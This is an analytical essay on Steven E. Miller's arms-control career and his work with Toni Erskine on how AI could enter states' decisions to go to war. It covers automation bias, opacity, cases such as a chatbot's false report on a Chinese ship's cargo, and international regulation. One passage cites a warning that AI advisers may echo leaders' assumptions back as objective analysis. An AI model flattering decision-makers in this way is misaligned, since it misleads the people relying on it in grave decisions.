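# Steven E. Miller on AI and the decision to go to war

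## Steven E. Miller's career in arms control and at the journal International Security

Steven E. Miller is an American political scientist who works on nuclear weapons, arms control and the causes of war. He directs the International Security Program at the Belfer Center, a research centre within Harvard's school of government, and is editor-in-chief of the quarterly journal *International Security*. More recently he has written about artificial intelligence with the political theorist Toni Erskine. They argue that AI systems available now will soon help states decide whether to start a war, and that scholars and regulators have focused almost entirely on what AI does once a war is under way. They foresee four "complications": machines displace human judgement, people accept a computer's output without testing it, nobody can see how the system reached its answer, and the organisations that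 make the decision change around it.

### Posts at Harvard and elsewhere

According to the Belfer Center, Miller grew up in North Hollywood, California, studied at Occidental College and earned a doctorate in international relations at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy. By the spring of 1984 he was assistant director of Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, as the Belfer Center was then called. He has also taught defence and arms control studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and been a senior research fellow at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks the world's arsenals and military spending. As of November 2025, Pugwash's *Steve Miller* page still listed him as director of the Harvard programme, editor-in-chief of the journal and co-principal investigator of the Project on Managing the Atom, Harvard's research group on nuclear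 policy.

Pugwash is an international association that brings together scientists and policy people from rival states to discuss nuclear and other dangers. Miller was chair of its executive committee in 2013 and in 2021, when *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, his joint volume with the Russian arms control scholar Alexey Arbatov, came out. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences elected him a fellow in 2006, and he later helped run its work on nuclear order. He is a former member of the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the panel that sets the Doomsday Clock.

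### Deterrence and the incentive to strike first

Much of the vocabulary Miller uses to discuss AI comes from nuclear strategy. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the other side expect unacceptable harm. In his essay for the 2021 volume, Miller traces nuclear deterrence to the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who drafted the idea late in 1945. No gain would be worth a nuclear attack on one's own country, so an aggressor who expects nuclear retaliation will hold back. The threat depends on having nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, which is called a second-strike capability. If both rivals have one, neither gains by attacking first.

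Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for advantage. Washington and Moscow eventually wrote the concept into law in the 1991 START I treaty. The treaty's preamble, quoted in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of superpower arms control, treats stronger strategic stability as an interest of both sides.

Stability can fail in a crisis even when nobody wants war. The economist Thomas Schelling described the mechanism in 1960. Suppose one side would do slightly better by striking first than by waiting to be struck. Its rival knows this, and so has a reason to strike even sooner. The first side can work this out too, which gives it more reason to hurry. Each side's guesses about the other can alone turn a small initial advantage into a large temptation to strike first. Miller's remedy is the standard one of making forces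 so survivable that a surprise attack would gain nothing.

In the arms race, each superpower wanted to protect its own missiles while targeting the other's, so every new weapon on one side gave the other a new target. Planners had to order weapons years in advance by guessing what the other side would have, and they guessed high. By Miller's count, the two superpowers held more than seventy thousand warheads at the peak in 1986.

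Escalation is an increase in the scale or intensity of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. In *A Nuclear World Transformed*, Miller (2020) gives the example of a conventional strike on a radar or command post that also serves nuclear forces. The attacker may be trying to win a conventional battle, while the defender sees itself losing the ability to retaliate.

In the same essay, Miller combines these points in his account of North Korea. The regime punishes mistakes, so officers have reason to hide them. Its early-warning systems are crude and have little backup. Its leaders fear an American attack, perhaps with good reason, and their doctrine calls for using nuclear weapons pre-emptively. A false alarm could therefore go uncorrected and reach a leader who believes he will lose his arsenal if he waits. Miller adds that American policy increases this danger by keeping open the option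 of striking first. He infers this from doctrine and from how such regimes tend to work, because outsiders have no record of how Pyongyang decides, and the war scare of 2017 passed without a nuclear strike. Still, the account illustrates his method well, which is to ask who gains by moving first and then whether the people deciding would know what was happening.

The North Korean example also concerns the resort to force, meaning a state's decision to start a war or military intervention, as distinct from how it then fights. Law and ethics make the same distinction. *Jus ad bellum*, the body of legal and moral rules on when a state may go to war, covers whether Pyongyang may fire on a warning of attack. *Jus in bello*, the rules on conduct within a war, covers whether it may aim at a city. Miller had worked on a decision to go to war before AI was a factor, as co-author of *War with Iraq: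 Costs, Consequences, and Alternatives*, published in 2002, the year before the American invasion.

### Politics inside the state

*Politics over Promise* (Miller, 1984) examined why nuclear arsenals had grown even though the early doubts about arms control had largely been resolved. The field's founding theorists, writing around 1961, had worried about whether governments would accept arms control as a tool of security policy, whether anyone could check compliance, and whether the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously. By 1984 the answer to each was broadly yes, and compliance could be checked largely because of satellites. Yet between 1971 and 1980, the decade of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States doubled its deployed nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union tripled its own.

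Miller found much of the explanation in American domestic politics. A president has to bargain with his own government before he bargains with Moscow, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, have strong influence because the Senate listens to them. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests but settled for a partial ban in 1963 because he could not persuade the chiefs. Under Nixon, the chiefs and the defence secretary demanded a broad programme of new weapons in return for supporting SALT I. Thirty-four senators can then block a treaty. Elections also disrupt negotiation, because campaigns interrupt talks and each new administration spends about a year reviewing its predecessor's policy, so as many as two years in four may be bad for negotiation. Miller concluded that any agreement that could overcome these obstacles would have to be modest.

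That conclusion was too strong. Three years later the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated an entire class of missile, and START I followed with deep cuts. Miller did allow that a determined president could override most of the obstacles, but the more cases that exception has to cover, the less his general claim explains. His evidence was also almost all American, and he acknowledged that little was known about the Soviet side. His approach has lasted better than his prediction. He treats a state as a collection of offices, each with something to protect, which is useful when asking how a new technology affects a government.

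### The Ukrainian arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in several of the new states. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, promised the Americans that his country would give them up, but Ukraine then hesitated. Miller traced that hesitation in *Ukraine's Flawed Nuclear Diplomacy* while the outcome was still in doubt. In 1993 *Foreign Affairs* carried both sides of the argument over what Ukraine should do. Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, argued that Ukraine needed its own nuclear weapons because it could not defend itself with conventional weapons against a nuclear-armed Russia, and no state, including the United States, would give it a meaningful guarantee.

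Miller wrote the reply, *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He opposed the claims that Ukrainian nuclear weapons would stabilize the region and protect Ukraine, but he began by conceding that both claims were serious and, at first sight, convincing.

Policy followed Miller's position. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States pledged not to threaten or use force against Ukraine's territory. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association points out that the memorandum is a political document with no means of enforcement. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, so Mearsheimer has the stronger argument about the worth of outside guarantees. But events since 1994 do not show whether a Ukrainian deterrent would have worked. Ukraine would have had to build secure nuclear forces and a reliable chain of command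 next to a far stronger nuclear power, which would have had good reason to act before they were ready.

### The rise and decline of nuclear order

The American and Russian academies of science jointly published the 2021 volume. Miller's essay divides the nuclear age into three periods: unregulated competition until about 1970, managed rivalry until about 2000, and erosion since. The middle period produced a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, tight limits on missile defence, ceilings on offensive forces followed by cuts, and regular talks. Miller traces the start of the erosion to the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)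 Treaty ended in 2019.

That left New START, which Miller called the only remaining negotiated limit on American and Russian nuclear forces. It has now expired. President Putin has offered to keep to its limits anyway, but the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank hostile to such deals, wants Washington to refuse, arguing that Russia violated the treaty for years and is still expanding its arsenal.

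Miller views the SALT years more warmly here than he did in 1984. This is partly because the INF and START I treaties had since been signed, and partly because he now compares arms control with a world without treaties rather than with what the theorists once hoped for. He quotes the political scientist Brendan Green, who dismisses Cold War arms control as "a wildly popular show about nothing". Miller replies that limits made the other side's future forces predictable and so took some of the fear out of planning. This is plausible but hard to test. Miller acknowledges the common view that the treaties recorded a levelling-off in arsenals that would have happened anyway, and argues only that arsenals could have grown larger without them.

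Arbatov's companion essay, "Mad Momentum Redux?", emphasises technology more. The title comes from a 1967 speech in which the American defence secretary Robert McNamara warned that when a weapon works, there is pressure to buy far too many. Arbatov's best example is the missile with several independently aimed warheads. The United States developed it to overwhelm a future Soviet missile defence. After negotiations made such a defence unlikely, Washington deployed the missiles anyway to gain a lead in warheads. The Soviet Union caught up within the decade, and Americans panicked that their land-based missiles were vulnerable.

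Miller had used the same episode in 1984 to show the power of the Pentagon, whose opposition helped keep a ban on multiple warheads out of SALT I. The two readings are compatible, since the military did not want to bargain away a technology in which it led, and nobody was responsible for asking what would happen when the other side had it too. By 2021 Miller was listing AI among the technologies that might make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy.

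### International Security and its articles on AI

Miller's Harvard programme edits *International Security*, a peer-reviewed journal published by the MIT Press. At journals of this kind, outside specialists assess the manuscripts, the editors decide which to print, and the editor-in-chief is responsible for the result. Publishing an article does not mean endorsing it, so the journal's articles on AI present their authors' views and are not evidence of Miller's.

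The best-known article on AI and war in *International Security* is *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. They argue that AI makes people more important in war. They break a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, summarises as data about a situation, prediction from those data, judgement about what to do given one's goals and values, and action. When the price of one ingredient of a product falls, people use more of it, and the ingredients that go with it become more valuable. Similarly, machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable.

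If a warning system estimates a 70 per cent chance of an incoming attack, a government cannot decide whether to fire from that number alone. It must also judge how much worse it would be to ignore a real attack than to respond to a false one, and no amount of sensor data can settle that. Armies at war may lack the plentiful records and settled aims that businesses using machine learning often have, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect uncertainty, friction inside organisations and constant controversy rather than the fast robotic wars that others expect. An earlier version, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, described human judgement in its subtitle as both an organisational strength and a strategic liability.

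Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument depends on whether people keep making the judgements. Their article appeared before general-purpose language models came into wide use, and these models will readily rank a set of options and produce a case for one of them. The argument also depends on what "important" means. Judgement could become more valuable without governments supplying more of it, and a tired official may well exercise less when a machine gives a confident-sounding answer. Goldfarb and Lindsay could therefore be right about what good decisions need even if Erskine and Miller are right about what states will do.

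Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, asks whether AI can prevent strategic surprises like Pearl Harbor. He expects it to improve planning and short-term political forecasting. But the data needed to foresee an attack are often missing, corrupted, restricted by classification or law, or faked by an adversary's own AI, and leaders can still misread or politicise a sound warning. He concludes that states cannot rely on AI for judgement and that surprises will continue. Even so, a government that fears surprise has a motive to buy such a system and act on what it reports.

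## How AI could enter a state's decision to go to war

Most of Miller's writing on AI comes from a research project that Erskine led at the Australian National University, funded by the Australian Department of Defence. The two convened workshops there in June 2023 and July 2024. Contributors also tried out their recommendations on senior officials from four government departments, as Erskine records in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025). The first articles appeared in 2024 in a special issue of the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*, which opened with Erskine and Miller's *AI and the Decision to Go to War*. In 2025 the project sent policy recommendations to the UN Secretary-General and a longer version to the Department of Defence. A special issue of *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* contains thirteen more articles, with an introduction,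 Erskine and Miller's *Computer says, “war”* (2026), published in January. A conference roundtable in June 2026 marked the project's final stage, according to the British International Studies Association's programme entry, *Computer Says “War”?* (2026).

### Two routes into the decision

Erskine and Miller describe two ways existing technology could affect whether states use force. A state could authorise an automated self-defence system to detect an attack and respond without a human decision at that moment. It could also use decision-support software, which gives people predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to them.

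The call for papers for the second special issue, *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024) in Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance, gives cyber defence as an example of automated self-defence. Suppose sensors on a national power network record a burst of unusual traffic. Software compares it with known attacks, classifies it as hostile and traces it to servers in another country. It then selects a response, such as disabling those servers, and carries it out before anyone at the defence ministry has read the alert. If a third party routed the attack through those servers to hide its origin, the state has struck a country that had no part in the attack.

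People still made a choice in this case, but months earlier, when they defined what counts as an attack and listed the permitted responses. Erskine and Miller also mention autonomous underwater vehicles. When vehicles from two rival navies meet, each follows rules that its own side wrote in secret, so nobody has been able to test how the two sets of rules interact.

AI could be used for decision support when, for example, a neighbouring state moves troops to the border and calls it an exercise. A system would take in satellite images, intercepted messages and records of earlier build-ups, and estimate the chance of an invasion. It might also project how the neighbour would react to several possible responses, and recommend one. The leaders would then decide. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the predictive part has already been tested by the consultancy Rhombus Power and by contractors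 who worked with American special forces on a tool to predict Taliban attacks.

Recommending a response is a bigger step than predicting an invasion. Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision so that people judge the goals and the possible losses, but software that ranks the options already weighs some losses against others, whether or not anyone chose the weights deliberately.

AI already has an indirect influence on the decision to go to war, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information that reaches leaders. Erskine and Miller expect more direct influence to follow. The line between the two is hard to draw. A minister who reads an analyst's paraphrase of a program's estimate is relying on the same estimate as one who reads it on a screen, but may not know that a program produced it and so may not think to question the program.

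### Is it inevitable?

In 2024 Erskine and Miller wrote that AI would inevitably have a more direct influence on decisions to go to war, and they expected this soon. They gave two reasons. AI was spreading through other kinds of decision, and states felt they had to match their rivals. In 2026 they added a third reason, technology companies' move into defence work. BISA's *Anticipating the Future of War* (2024), the outline of a conference panel that June, also describes more direct influence as "unavoidable", but says AI's contribution so far has been limited and indirect.

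Their examples of AI's spread are criminal justice, medical diagnosis and aviation. People in these fields make similar decisions many times, so they can compare the software's advice with what happened next. States seldom start wars, and the cases differ a great deal, so a government has good reason to distrust a system that advises on war, but it may still use one. Officials who already use a chatbot to research, summarise and draft could bring AI into the decision by continuing to work the same way when the subject is war.

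Rivalry is a better argument for automating self-defence than for using AI in decision support. A defender who waits for a minister's approval may lose to an attacker whose software acts in milliseconds, but a rival cabinet that takes advice from a chatbot imposes no such deadline. Rivalry also has not pushed states into every possible use of AI. Erskine and Miller themselves report very little appetite anywhere for letting machines decide on nuclear use, even though automation could make retaliation more certain. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong, because states can refuse, at least where the danger is obvious.

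The evidence on companies is more detailed. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models but kept its ban on using them for weapons. That November Anthropic joined the data firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Meta made its Llama models available to the same customers. Scale AI turned Llama into a product that it advertised for planning military operations, although Meta's published policy still prohibited military use. OpenAI partnered with the defence company Anduril in December, and in February 2025 Google removed from its principles a promise not to build AI for weapons. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels.

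The companies defend all this as a moral duty to help democracies win a race with China. Erskine and Miller respond that the companies are helping to create the race they describe and are profiting from it. OpenAI, for instance, has told the US government that the race is effectively lost unless American firms are allowed to train their models on copyrighted work.

These deals are good evidence that companies are offering such systems, but weaker evidence that cabinets want such advice when they consider war, because the announcements are sales material and mostly concern intelligence, operational planning and air defence. Erskine and Miller acknowledge that the promised systems would mainly support decisions, but they argue that building them into command systems makes a later move to automation feasible. They also suggest that war itself has arguably become part of the industry's business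 model. They offer little support for this, and companies can make plenty of money from armies in peacetime.

In a passage on why regulators overlook the problem, they also concede that their forecast "remains speculative". This is hard to reconcile with "imminent and inevitable" a few pages earlier. The evidence supports the more modest claim that AI advice will very probably reach leaders considering war, while automated self-defence depends on choices that states can still make either way.

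### Two reports from 2026

By the end of 2026 there was some direct evidence for the forecast about advice. In October *TIME* reported that President Trump had spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, at an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. Relaying the report in *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, Tomazin (2026) writes that Trump asked how Venezuelans might react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would welcome it. The following month Trump ordered the raid that seized Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets. According to officials, Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

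This is close to what Erskine and Miller predicted, since a head of state consulted an existing product about a military intervention that he went on to order. But Tomazin's headline overstates the story, which is evidence that Trump consulted a chatbot but doesn't show that its answer changed his mind. American forces were already attacking Venezuelan boats when he asked. The sourcing is also thin. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) points out that the account relies on an anonymous official and that *TIME* printed no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or his company xAI.

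Trump's question was also narrow. Grok correctly forecast how a crowd would react, but the harder question was what would happen to Venezuela afterwards. According to Tomazin, the country had still not held free elections in October. A leader impressed by the easy forecast may trust the next answer more than he should.

Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them as if they were objective analysis. The Grok story may be an example, though a weak one. Grok's description of Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular suited Trump, but plenty of people with no wish to please Trump would have described Maduro the same way.

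The other report, Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 2026), concerns intelligence analysis. It describes an intelligence report that circulated through the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, and falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

According to *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a blog summary of CNN's story, an analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and produced the nuclear conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to write the conclusion up as a standard intelligence report. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials found the error and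 stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the assessment "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not comment.

This case belongs to the indirect route because nobody was deliberating about war with China, yet it seems to have come closer to an unwanted war than anything in the Grok story. The officers who acted on the report did not need any special trust in AI, because the second use of AI had made the first one's output look like ordinary, checked intelligence.

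Both cases differ from the better-known reports about targeting. The systems that recommended targets to Israeli forces in Gaza were used in a war Israel was already fighting. The United States was at war with Iran in the spring of 2026, but it was at peace with China.

### The "illusion" of human AI

Erskine and Miller think that leaders will defer to AI partly because language models sound human. They define AI as the capacity of machines to imitate aspects of intelligent human behaviour, and they emphasise the word "imitate". In their account, a language model predicts which symbol is likely to come next, without deliberating, understanding or reflecting. A false statement is not a malfunction, because the model was never designed to seek the truth. They write that the models "always make things up" and that the result sometimes happens to match reality.

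They also say there is no basis for the claim that AI has reached, or is about to reach, human-level general intelligence. They fear that people in power will believe a machine has sought the truth and weighed the ethics, and will then hand it decisions they ought to make themselves, and the blame for those decisions. They are not worried that AI will escape human control.

The technical part of this argument proves less than it seems to, because knowing that a model produces text by predicting the next symbol does not settle how good the text can be. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system built around a language model, solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A separate program checked every step and would have rejected any proof with an invalid one. A system that matched reality only by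 chance could not do this. Whether the system "understands" the proofs is a separate question, and it may not matter to a government that wants a correct answer.

Forecasting is closer to what a war cabinet needs, and there too a government can test a system without first deciding whether the system thinks. It can put the same questions to the software and to its own analysts, and later compare how often each was right.

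Models still state falsehoods confidently, as the case of the Chinese ship illustrates. But some models guess much less often than others, and the idea that all models always make things up doesn't help tell them apart. The difference matters a good deal when a model is used to prepare a briefing, and the minister reading it probably doesn't know which kind was used.

So the argument that leaders should not defer to a machine because it only imitates thought is no longer convincing. There are still other reasons to worry about deference. The answers to questions in a forecasting contest can be checked later, but if a government attacks first because a system predicted an attack, nobody may ever learn whether the prediction was right. An enemy also has a strong reason to feed the system false data. And reliability makes people careless. Staff who have seen a system get nineteen predictions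 right will not look very hard at the twentieth, even though it may be the most important.

Erskine and Miller argue that even a perfect forecast would not settle whether a war is worth fighting, and that someone has to be accountable for that choice. This part of their argument does not depend on AI performing poorly.

If AI forecasts are as good as those of the best professionals, a leader who ignores them and trusts his instincts is not obviously acting more responsibly than one who uses them. Governments misjudged Iraq in 2003 without AI. The sensible aim would be for leaders to use such forecasts while keeping people around them who can tell when one is wrong, though this gets harder as the systems become better at forecasting than those people.

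### The gap in international rules

Governments have negotiated about military AI for years but have almost never discussed its use in deciding whether to go to war, Erskine and Miller find. Their main example is the Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which the United States led and 51 countries signed in November 2023. It deals with weapons systems and asks states to make sure they comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct within war. The rules on starting a war are in the UN Charter.

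They offer several explanations. An autonomous weapon looks like something to regulate because it kills people, whereas a program that summarises intelligence for a minister looks like office software, and may well be the same product that offices use. Deliberations about war are also secret, and states dislike outside limits on how they make decisions.

The UN Charter's ban on force applies to a war that a machine recommended, as it does to any other. There is no rule about how a government reaches its decision, and there was none before AI either. So the gap looks less like an oversight than Erskine and Miller suggest by calling it a "blind spot".

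They do see some progress. In September 2024, 61 states supported the non-binding Blueprint for Action at a summit in Seoul. It lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI, and refers to the UN Charter. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. His June 2025 report summarises the Australian project's recommendations.

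Erskine and Miller write that the articles in their 2026 issue both "prompted and foreshadowed" this shift. It is fair to say the articles foreshadowed it, since contributors presented early versions at the July 2024 workshop. But it is doubtful that they prompted the resolution, because the Assembly acted a month before the January 2025 deadline for submissions to Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance.

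They leave open what a rule should require, and whether it should bind states, companies or both. Compliance would be very hard to check. Cold War arms control worked partly because satellites could count missiles, as Miller wrote in 1984, but they cannot detect whether a president has consulted a chatbot. Rules a government imposes on itself look more practical. If the American military had required analysts to mark which parts of a report came from AI, someone might have questioned the claim about the Chinese ship's cargo before aircraft took off.

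The most recent negotiations have returned to weapons. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 states, meeting in Geneva, to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" on autonomous weapons, as Deen reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). The delegates committed only to developing rules by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the states did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Such rules might cover an armed underwater drone that starts a clash on its own, but they would not cover a decision-support system in a cabinet room.

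## The four complications of AI in decisions on war

Erskine and Miller drew up the four complications as questions for other scholars to discuss at their first workshop in 2023. The contributors' answers are mostly forecasts, argued from law, ethics, organisation theory and the history of earlier technologies. Automation bias has firmer support, because psychologists have tested for it in other kinds of work since at least the 1990s, and the 2026 issue includes an experiment on American officers. For the other complications, readers mostly have to judge whether each step in the argument linking the software to war is plausible.

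### Displaced human judgement

When a government judges whether a rival will attack, it assumes that the rival's decisions are made by people who fear war and understand warnings. Erskine and Miller argue that AI can make this assumption false. An automated system follows its rules even when a frightened official would have held back, and it acts before an official could step in. Decision-support software can have a similar effect if leaders approve its recommendations without much thought.

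Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes how two automated systems could start a fight that neither government wanted. State A's armed underwater vehicles meet State B's vehicles just outside State A's territorial sea. State A's vehicles move closer and switch on active sonar to find out what the others are carrying. State B has trained its vehicles to jam an adversary's sonar, so they jam it. State A has trained its vehicles to treat jamming as hostile and respond with warning shots, so they fire. State B built its vehicles to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they launch missiles that sink all of State A's vehicles.

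A warning shot gives the other crew a chance to turn back, and most captains would understand that. State B's vehicles detect only that something has fired towards them. Nothing has malfunctioned, and each rule looks sensible by itself, but neither state had expected its vehicles to meet another unmanned system.

Sinking a few unmanned vehicles kills nobody, and two governments that wanted peace could probably stop there. People die in Deeks's other two scenarios. In one, poorly trained or tested vehicles mistake two warships passing lawfully for attackers and sink them. In the other, an enemy corrupts the training data, and the vehicles fire on a neutral country's cruise ship with 1,000 passengers aboard.

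Whether a state is responsible for such a mistake depends on how careful the law requires it to be. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but it sets no standard of care for deciding that one has. On a strict reading, a state that fires when there has been no attack breaks the law, however careful it was. A more lenient reading excuses an honest mistake that a reasonable state could have made. The United States suggested a similar reading after its navy shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and several other governments seemed to agree.

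Deeks tentatively takes the lenient view. According to the summary in Erskine's policy report, an AI error that leads to force is probably unlawful unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognised excuse. This shifts attention to the people who built, tested and deployed the system. Deeks would expect them to use good training data, test the system in realistic conditions and review its legality. She would also like them to have friendly hackers attack it and to test it against an ally's system before sending it to sea. By that standard, both states in the sonar case would struggle to justify their conduct, because each could have guessed that other navies were building similar vehicles.

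Deeks advises Australia to run such tests with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which also includes the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The tests would catch some bad interactions, but the dangerous ones are with rivals, whose rules are secret. She also advises states not to replace people with machines that are no more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. That is sensible, though real attacks are so rare that a navy would have trouble measuring the accuracy of its people or its machines.

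The engineers Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams extend the concern to decision-support systems, which they think will become too complex for their users to understand fully. They suggest an independent regulator like those that oversee other very hazardous technologies. Other contributors examine the problem in nuclear forces, where opinion is divided on whether AI would worsen a crisis or help leaders recognise a rival's fear.

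### Automation bias

People who work with automated systems can accept a computer's output without testing it (automation bias) or distrust output that is sound (algorithm aversion). Defense One (2026) describes a study of both errors that compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. Participants had to identify a military target in an imagined scenario, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Because such a task has a right answer, researchers can count how often people accept a computer's mistakes, but deference is harder to detect in a decision to go to war, where there is no known right answer to check against.

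People who routinely defer to software also get worse at making their own judgements. Erskine adds two dangers that are specific to war. One is "misplaced responsibility", where leaders who treat software as responsible for a decision feel less obliged to show restraint. The other is "predicted permissibility", where software may give one confident answer and make a doubtful case for war look settled. The rules on going to war require several uncertain judgements, including whether an attack is coming, whether peaceful means have run out and whether the war would do more harm than good.

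Suppose a program forecasts that a neighbour will very probably invade within a week. Diplomacy might still prevent the invasion, but a cabinet given a firm number may feel that it needs no further reason to strike first. This danger depends a good deal on how the software presents its results. An estimate of 60 per cent could restrain a leader whose advisers had told him an attack was certain.

In the policy report, Erskine recommends teaching leaders how these systems work, designing them so that nobody mistakes them for responsible agents, and stating explicitly that political and military leaders remain responsible. She also wants new international norms on when states may use such software at all. Warnings built into the software are probably the weakest of these measures, because people stop reading them. Two other contributors focus on who reads the output. The sociologist Jenny Davis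 wants "experts in the loop", meaning senior officers and intelligence specialists with some training in AI, rather than technicians who know the software but not the adversary. Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo wants governments to assign some staff to challenge AI analysis, and to make this a habit before a crisis begins.

Paul Lushenko, a lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, ran the experiment on officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge descriptions of systems whose features vary, to show which features raise or lower trust. *Trust but verify*, the Modern War Institute's account of his research on battlefield AI, explains that he varied nine features, covering how the military uses the technology, what results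 it brings and who oversees it.

According to his brief in the policy report, officers generally trust AI, and their trust depends on three sets of conditions. They prefer systems that are precise, non-lethal and overseen by humans. They also care whether a system protects civilians and soldiers and helps the mission succeed, and whether regulators, especially international ones, supervise it. The finding on international regulation is surprising because governments often resist such rules, arguing that they would hold back their armed forces.

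*Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) had found more scepticism, with service members overall questioning the merits of working with machines in an imagined war against an adversary nearly as strong as the United States. The evidence therefore does not support a simple conclusion that officers do or do not trust AI. The 2023 survey also measured attitudes rather than behaviour. An officer who says he trusts only supervised systems may still approve a recommendation in a crisis without checking it. If the promise of human oversight makes officers trust a system more, it could even lead them to check it less. The survey took place less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the people who decide on war are mostly politicians.

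### Renic and Vold on whether AI helps leaders reason

The sharpest disagreement about automation bias is between Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics at the University of New South Wales, and Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto. Vold notes that tired and frightened people make poor decisions and that commanders short of time rely on intuition. She suggests that software could reduce the number of possible plans they have to consider, help them picture the terrain and the forces on it, and alert them when they are too exhausted to think clearly. Her example of exhaustion is the White House Situation Room on the day after the September 11 attacks. She does not claim that these benefits outweigh the risks.

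Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, doubts that AI can judge whether a war is likely to succeed, though the task seems well suited to it. Just war theory, the main Western tradition of thought on the ethics of war, holds that a state should not fight without a reasonable prospect of success. Renic admits that people have a dismal record of judging this. In 2022, for instance, Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine's resistance to collapse quickly. But he argues that software may not be able to learn the answer from past wars, because success means something different in each. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Luck and the will to fight also affect the outcome, and nobody can measure them in advance.

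Miller's deeper worry is that leaders will stop asking what purpose a victory would serve. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as counts of enemy dead and neglected the country's history and politics. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, a good forecasting system would have correctly predicted a quick military victory, but the country collapsed afterward.

Both examples show leaders making this mistake without AI. In the Libyan case, the imagined forecast was sound, and the mistake was to ask only about the fighting. A government can ask a current model what might happen afterwards, and will probably get a useful list of dangers. Renic is right that the model cannot decide how much suffering a better government in Tripoli would be worth. He gives less reason to think that using a model would stop leaders from considering that question.

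Most of Vold's proposals concern terrain, weather, available forces and possible manoeuvres, so they would improve advice on how a war might go more than the decision to start it. Having software narrow the list of plans is also risky, because a commander cannot consider an option that was removed before he saw it.

So the dispute is about whether help with the measurable parts of a decision gives leaders more time for the other parts or leads them to think those parts matter less. Neither author has evidence on this, but researchers could get some by running the same crisis exercise with and without the software and recording how much time each group spends on the aims of the war and what would follow it. Renic calls for studies of which interfaces preserve users' ability to make moral judgements and overrule the system. He also wants governments to leave people time to deliberate, even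 if that makes the process less efficient.

### Opacity and accountability

A government that goes to war has to give reasons to its citizens and to other states. In 2024 Erskine and Miller warned that machine learning could make this difficult, because the people who rely on such a system often do not know how it reached its answer. They described this as a problem of legitimacy, meaning whether others accept the decision as rightful. By 2026 they had added accountability. Opaque software makes it harder to establish who should answer for a war that turns out to be illegal or unjust.

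A government does not have to explain its software if it has other evidence. When a program detects an invasion force in satellite images, ministers can publish the images. Persuading other governments is harder when the program's estimate is the main evidence, because they cannot check a number alone. Claims from secret human sources are also hard to check, as were those about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

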